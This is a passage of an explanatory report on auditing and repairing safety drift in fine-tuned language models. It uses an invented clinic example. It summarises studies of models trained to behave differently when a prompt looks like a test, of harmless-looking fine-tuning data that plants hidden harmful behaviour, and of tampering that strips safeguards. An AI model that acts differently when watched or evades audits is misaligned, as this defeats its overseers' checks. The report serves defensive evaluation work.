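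The effect can be much larger when a program searches through many options. Hamm and Zhang cite OPRO, a method for improving prompts automatically, whose accuracy was 5 to 20 points higher on the questions used for tuning than on the test questions.

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Acceptance Cards*, looked for the same problem in defences applied during fine-tuning. They trained models to behave differently when a prompt looked like a test than in ordinary use, and measured how much each defence reduced the difference. The most promising defence reduced it by 15.6 points on 48 questions but by only 5.2 points on 300 new ones, too little to rule out chance. The new questions covered different subjects, which may partly explain the smaller reduction. The defence also lowered the model's accuracy in ordinary use by 11.9 points. None of the 46 combinations of defence and settings passed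 all four of the team's checks, but 31 lacked the data for the first check.

It isn't clear how much this affects SafeTune's clinical results. Seth and colleagues tuned each patch separately, but they don't state which prompts they used. The scores suggest that they tested on 200 of HarmBench's 400 prompts, so they could have tuned on the other 200. If they tuned and tested on the same 200, the published refusal rates are probably a little too high.

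The clinic could tune a patch as follows:

1. Divide the harmful prompts, the harmless prompts and the ordinary medical questions into a calibration set and a test set. Near-copies must go into the same set, or the test will repeat what the clinic has already tuned on. *Lost in Refusal* checked for overlap between its training and task-test instructions with MinHash, a fast way to find texts that share much of their wording.
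2. Try several strengths on the calibration set, along with the weighted-average control described earlier.
3. Choose the weakest setting that meets every limit with some room to spare. More strength would add refusals that the clinic doesn't need and could damage the model.
4. Fix all the settings and run the test set once.

If the repair fails, adjusting its strength and rerunning the test turns the test set into a second calibration set. Hamm and Zhang limit this problem by returning to the search only whether a candidate passed, without its scores or answers. The clinic could do this by having one person tune the repair and another run the test. Even pass-or-fail results reveal some information about the test set, so the clinic will eventually need new prompts.

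### Setting the limits

A repair can raise the average score and still make the model much worse at one kind of task. In Hamm and Zhang's experiments, a language model repeatedly edited a prompt for several kinds of reasoning task, and the system kept each edit that raised the average. In 13 of 30 runs, performance on one kind of task fell well below its starting level at some point while the average went up. The final scores never showed the loss. When the system also compared performance on each kind of task with its starting level, no such drop occurred in any of 30 runs.

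Their acceptance rule has two parts:

average(new) − average(current) ≥ τ

score(new, c) ≥ anchor(c) − η, for every category c

The margin τ keeps the system from accepting improvements that are only noise. The tolerance η is the largest loss allowed in any category. The rule measures that loss from an anchor score, which should not fall over time. If the clinic compared each new release only with the previous one and allowed a 5-point loss, five releases could all pass while losing 25 points in total.

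The rule also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it is weak for tests of ordinary size. With probability at least 1 − δ, every score in a round of testing is within

ε = √(ln(2Km/δ) / 2n)

of its true value, where K is the number of categories, m the number of models and n the number of prompts in each category. With four categories, two models, 200 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is 12.0 points. No category can then fall more than η + 2ε below its start, which is 29 points if η is 5. Reducing ε to 2 points would take about 7,200 prompts per category. The clinic would do better with the paired intervals described earlier, which are only approximate but much narrower.

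A repair needs different anchors for different tests:

- **Refusal and over-refusal:** the reference model, because the repair should restore its behaviour.
- **Task score:** the drifted checkpoint, because the repair should keep what the fine-tune taught. If the clinic used the reference model here, it could accept a repair that simply undid the fine-tune.
- **Harm in the model's own field:** a fixed limit, because the reference model may be unacceptable too, as it was in SafeTune's finance case.

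The clinic should write down the limits before it sees any scores, and require the worse end of each 95% interval to meet them. A small test then makes it harder for a repair to pass. A missing test should also count as a failure, as it does for Konrad and colleagues.

### Three candidates for the clinic

Suppose that the clinic tries a weight patch, unlearning with NPO, and constrained fine-tuning with SafeGrad. All the numbers in the table are invented.

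| Test | Limit | Reference | Drifted | Patch | NPO | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (of 440) | At most 5 points below reference | 85.0% | 61.4% | 82.7% | 98.6% | 85.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused (of 250) | At most 5 points above reference | 10.0% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Consultations handled correctly (of 400) | At most 4 points below drifted | 62.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
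| Unsafe replies to a pharmacist's requests (of 200) | Below 5% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

NPO has the best results on both tests of harmful requests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would release it. But the clinic should reject it because it handles fewer consultations correctly and refuses 38% of harmless questions, so many worried parents would get no help.

The patch fails less obviously, and only on the test written for the clinic's own work. The patched model meets the three general limits but still gives unsafe replies to 6.5% of the requests about drug misuse and forged prescriptions.

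SafeGrad passes, but the clinic must check the intervals to confirm this. Suppose it refuses nine harmless questions that the reference model answered, and answers four that the reference refused. Its over-refusal rate is then 2.0 points higher, with a margin of 2.8. The upper end of the interval is 4.8 points, just within the limit. For the pharmacist's requests, three unsafe replies out of 200 give an interval that reaches about 4.3%, also within the limit.

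An average would hide these differences. If the clinic scored every row so that higher was better and took the mean, the drifted model would average 79.1, NPO 82.8, the patch 85.3 and SafeGrad 86.7. A rule that accepted any improvement in this average over the drifted model would accept all three repairs.

The clinic needs to repeat the tests in three languages, for a total of 12. Even if a good repair had a 95% chance of passing each test, it would pass all 12 only 54% of the time, assuming independent results. The clinic can reduce the risk of rejecting a good repair by using more prompts or setting realistic limits in advance, but not by repeating a failed test until it passes. If no candidate passes, the clinic can keep using its previous model or correct its training data and start again.

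### Versions, the deployment gate and rollback

Once a repair passes, the clinic can release it through SafeTune's promotion gate. Seth and colleagues mention only safety thresholds for the gate, so the clinic should check that the gate also blocks any release that fails the clinic's limits on over-refusal or task score.

Commercial services already use such gates. Microsoft tests the models that customers fine-tune on its service and blocks any that produce harmful content too often. The customer gets a message naming the categories of harmful content, such as violence or self-harm. The message covers nothing else, so a model that refused every request would presumably pass. OpenAI also tests every fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety checks*.

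A gate's results can change even when the developer changes nothing. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that one fine-tuned model had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but a second model trained later with the same data, seed and settings had failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. It's unclear from the exchange whether the tests or the training had changed, and the customer had no way to find out.

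The clinic can avoid this uncertainty by recording everything that could affect a verdict:

- the exact versions of the reference model, the training data and SafeTune
- the repair method, its settings and the random seed
- the judge's version and instructions, the test prompts and the limits
- every answer and verdict, stored securely
- the sampling settings and any steering or filters in the live service

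The gate can also break. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a medical deepfake detector that tests and adopts changes to itself. A five-character error in its scorer made every comparison a tie, and because ties passed, the system accepted every proposed change for a day. Its developers then added a check that discards a round of testing if the unchanged system reproduces less than 70% of the predictions already known to be correct. The clinic could test its own gate on the drifted checkpoint and on a dummy model that always apologises, both of which a working gate should reject.

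Rollback needs a trigger as well as a stored copy. *MedForge-RSI* restores its best earlier version when the test score falls by more than 3 points. This threshold would be too sensitive for the clinic if it tested with 200 new harmful prompts each month. At a true refusal rate of 85%, chance alone would lower the score by more than 3 points from one month to the next about a fifth of the time. Using the same prompts each month would reduce the noise, as would confirming a fall with a second, larger test. A single clearly dangerous answer to a patient should trigger an immediate review, whatever the average score.

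The clinic should restore the whole earlier package, including its steering, filters and sampling settings, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new versions of these. It should also practise the rollback before the first release and run the gate on the restored service.

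## What a passing audit does not rule out

Suppose the Lisbon clinic's repaired model passes every test and goes live. The audit measured how one set of weights, in one numerical format, answered a fixed list of mostly single messages. In use, the model will have longer conversations with patients, read letters and book appointments. The clinic may also compress the model to save memory, and will probably retrain it within a year or so. Any of these differences could make the audit score inaccurate.

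### Long conversations

SafeTune's published tests do not cover hidden instructions, images or attacks spread over several messages. The library includes experimental guards for long conversations, but Seth and colleagues report no results for them.

Scores on single messages only partly predict behaviour in conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored the same models both ways and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of scores. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single messages to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth.

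*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations about medical ethics, each with three user messages. Two language models graded every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10. The median grade was about 9.5 after the first message, 6.5 after the second and 5.5 after the third. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to growing pressure over the conversation. But each conversation starts with an innocent question and moves to more harmful ones, so the later requests may have been harder to handle safely. Sending the last request alone, in a new conversation, would separate the two explanations.

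Two medical models fine-tuned from Qwen3 scored lower than the originals, 4.50 against 5.60 at 8 billion parameters and 4.85 against 6.40 at 32 billion. Drift therefore shows up in conversations too, although a test with single messages might also have caught it.

The extra risk from sending an attack as several messages may also be limited to fewer kinds of attack than average scores suggest. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, replayed each attack both as one message and as several. Almost all of the advantage of using several messages came from one family of attacks.

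### Tools, documents and images

The gap is much larger when a model can use tools, such as functions for sending email or transferring money. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and with tools. The table shows the share of requests each model refused. In the middle column, the model could see the tools but was told to answer in prose.

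| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 53.5% | 45.4% |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is 0.24, so a developer who chose among these models by their chat scores would do little better than one who chose at random.

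Some of the chat refusals may not have been about safety, because the requests ask for actions that a model without tools can't carry out. Llama-3.1-8B also refused about 32% of the harmless requests in chat, and it usually gave no reason for refusing the harmful ones. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because Qwen3-8B cited harm in about 96% of its chat answers to harmful requests, yet refused only 54% of those requests when told to use tools.

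In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) counted only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. When they made similar requests with tools available, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. Command R's 10% is not very reassuring, because the model called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The requests in the tool test also named particular tools, so the change in wording may account for some of the effect.

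Compared with a neutral prompt, a system prompt with explicit safety rules cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Steering toward refusal nearly eliminated unsafe calls only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the answers. A developer who calibrated a steering repair in chat should therefore recalibrate it with the tools switched on.

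An agent can refuse less often without being more harmful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) placed language models inside research agents. When GPT-6-Luna ran inside one of them, DrugAgent, explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, and successful attacks also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. An audit should therefore record what the agent did as well as whether it refused.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that giving image-capable models tools raised the rate at which they failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 points. For open models, the rate rose from 40.7% to 47.7%. The tests with and without tools both used images, so the results don't show how well a text audit predicts behaviour with images. A company whose model accepts images needs to test it with images.

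These tool studies compare models or settings, but none measures the same model before and after a repair. So nobody knows whether a repair that restores refusals in chat also restores them when the model can use tools. The clinic could find out for its own model by running the same tool tasks on the reference, drifted and repaired versions.

Two benchmarks described in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) would help. MT-AgentRisk contains harmful tasks delivered over several messages, and ASEval places unwanted instructions inside ordinary tool-using tasks. Both pair each harmful case with a harmless one, so they can also reveal needless refusals. Where possible, the clinic should score the agent's actions directly from a log of tool calls, because in *APort Vault*, one of the two language models used as judges missed 35.6% of the attacks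 that the log confirmed had succeeded.

### Compressing the model after the audit

Developers often compress a finished model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Lost in Refusal* found that using 4 bits per weight instead of the usual 16 cut Tiny Aya's memory use by about 62%. Four bits allow only 16 different values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared among a group of weights. Rounding each weight to the nearest available value can change the model's answers.

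The team tested two 4-bit formats on Tiny Aya before any fine-tuning. NF4, which packs its 16 values more closely near zero, raised the average flagged rate over four languages by 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.6). A uniform format, whose values are evenly spaced, raised it by 0.2 points (−1.2 to 1.5), which is consistent with no change. The 2.7-point difference between the formats is probably real, since its margin of error is roughly 2 points. But each figure comes from a single run, on different hardware, and no human checked the judge's verdicts.

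NF4 also affected the fine-tuned and repaired models:

| Change under NF4, in points | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | +5.5 | +2.4 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.5 | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| SafeGrad | +2.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.9 |

In English, compressing the reference model to NF4 raised its flagged rate by 5.5 points, while fine-tuning it on harmless data raised the rate by only 0.9 points. A developer who audited the full-size model and then released the NF4 version would have missed the larger increase from compression.

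Under NF4 compression, SafeGrad's Korean flagged rate was still 9.9 points below that of plain fine-tuning. The best repair may therefore still rank first after compression but exceed a fixed limit. In the invented clinic example, the SafeGrad model gave three unsafe replies to the pharmacist's requests, which was within the 5% limit. A fourth would raise the upper end of the interval to 5.0%, and the model would fail.

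The team did not test two common ways of releasing a model. One is to use GGUF, a file format people often use to run models on their own computers. The other is to merge the LoRA matrices into the weights before compressing them, which could especially affect a small repair. Suppose compression rounds the weights to values 0.01 apart and the repair adds 0.002 to each weight. About four in five weights then round to the same value they would have without the repair, and the rest move by a full 0.01. The average shift is still 0.002, but it is much noisier, so only a test can show whether the repair still works.

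The clinic should therefore run its gate on the exact file it will release, loaded by the software that will serve it. If it compresses the model later, it should treat the compressed model as a new release. Smaller changes seem safer. Merging the LoRA matrices without compression changed Tiny Aya's flagged rate by at most 0.3 points. When the team moved the test from a laptop to a cloud GPU, none of eight rates changed significantly.

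### Checkpoints without a history

Many developers start from a fine-tuned model that somebody else published. They can measure how often it refuses, but without the matching reference model they can't tell how far it has drifted. A refusal rate of 60% on SafeTune's benchmarks would be a drop of 5.5 points for a model built from Qwen3-4B and 20.3 points for one built from Llama-3.1-8B.

Without a reference model, the developer also can't make a safety vector for a weight patch. A vector from a different model with matrices of the same size might load without an error, but there's no reason to expect it to restore refusals. If the publisher doesn't name the original model, the developer could subtract each likely candidate's weights from the checkpoint's. The original should usually leave by far the smallest difference, especially after a short LoRA fine-tune.

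Without the training data, the developer can't repeat the fine-tune with constraints, search the data for patients' names, or train a matched copy to test for emergent misalignment. They also can't check whether the publisher trained the model on the test prompts. A model trained on HarmBench's prompts paired with refusals could score very well on HarmBench and much worse on new requests.

The developer can still set absolute limits, write new test prompts, and try unlearning, steering or filters. Seth and colleagues consider it an open question whether SafeTune's intervention guide also works for a checkpoint with unknown drift and no training log. Answering it would require testing the guide on many outside checkpoints, preferably ones whose publishers kept the logs private until the repairs were finished. Publishers could avoid much of the problem by releasing the training settings, a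 description of the data and the exact name of the original model.

### Deliberately hidden behaviour

An ordinary audit relies on the assumption that nobody designed the model to pass it. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, showed that harmless-looking training data can introduce harmful behaviour without detection, so checking each training example is not enough.

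In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to audit fine-tuned models. The agent could read the training data, question both the original and fine-tuned models, and run a benchmark of harmful prompts. It then gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10. Several of the malicious models looked fairly safe on the standard benchmark, so the agent had to use the training data to decide what else to test.

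The team made over 1,400 audits across all its set-ups. The main result comes from 260 of them, with 20 audits of each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tunes. With every tool available, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious cases (90 of 160) at a false positive rate of 1% (one of 100). Its results with fewer tools show how much the missing history of an inherited checkpoint could matter:

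| What the agent could use | Detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% |
| All tools, including a benchmark adapted to the data | 56.2% |

Even these rates would produce mostly false alarms if malicious jobs were rare. Suppose that one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious and a provider audits 100,000 jobs:

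| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 56 of the 1,055 flagged jobs (5.3%) are malicious. A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. The jobs that pass are only slightly safer than average, and about one in 2,250 is still malicious.

For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one in 1,800. The test is far too small to measure a rate that low. One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%, and the 100 audits covered only five models. The detection rate also depends heavily on the threshold. When the team allowed no false alarms, detection with every tool dropped from 56.2% to 6.2%.

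Combining several audits looks promising. In a second set-up, agents could only inspect the training data and question both models. Ten agents audited each fine-tune, and another agent read their reports before giving the final score. This detected 49.4% of the malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools, but it requires at least ten times as many audits.

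The agent is less suitable for detecting accidental drift. It often gave benign fine-tunes high risk scores, and sometimes their safeguards had in fact weakened. The study counted these cases as false positives because nobody had intended harm, but a clinic would want to know about them. Egler and colleagues say that subtle, unintended damage remains a challenge. A paired comparison with the reference model is still the better tool for finding it.

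A clinic that wrote its own training data has little reason to suspect sabotage, so nearly every flag the agent raised would be a false positive. The agent would be more useful to a provider that fine-tunes models on strangers' data. Someone who downloads a checkpoint from a stranger may need the agent most, but usually doesn't have the training data it requires.

### How long a repair lasts

Further training can bring back behaviour that a repair has suppressed, so a passing audit applies only to the weights that were tested. If anyone changes those weights afterwards, the model may no longer pass.

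Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to measure how well safeguards hold up under nine kinds of modification. Five of the 21 open models they tested were versions with extra protection. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Results counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

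Every model could reach a harmfulness score above 0.74. The increase was smaller for models that already scored high, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, which went from 0.64 before any modification to 0.90 after the worst one. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size offered no obvious protection.

The defences mostly failed too. With four of the seven that the team applied itself, the model's average under malicious changes stayed within 0.04 of the unprotected model's, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR, one of the ready-made protected models, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any modification, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model.

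Developers worried only about accidental drift have a somewhat better option in CRL, another ready-made version. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harmfulness score was 0.26, against 0.35 for the unprotected model, without TAR's loss of ability. Tuning the defences' settings also helped against a much weaker attack. On Qwen3-8B, a tuned defence called Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07.

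These tests cover protection applied before release, so they don't show how well SafeTune's repairs would hold up. But they make it risky to assume a repair will survive in a model whose weights are public. If the clinic keeps its weights on its own servers, its own next fine-tune is a bigger concern than malicious changes.

Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs remain stable under repeated fine-tuning. The clinic could test this before release by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model on a few hundred recent consultations and running the gate again. If the copy fails, the clinic shouldn't add new training on top of the repaired checkpoint. For each update, it can instead return to the reference model and repeat the constrained fine-tune on the old and new consultations together.
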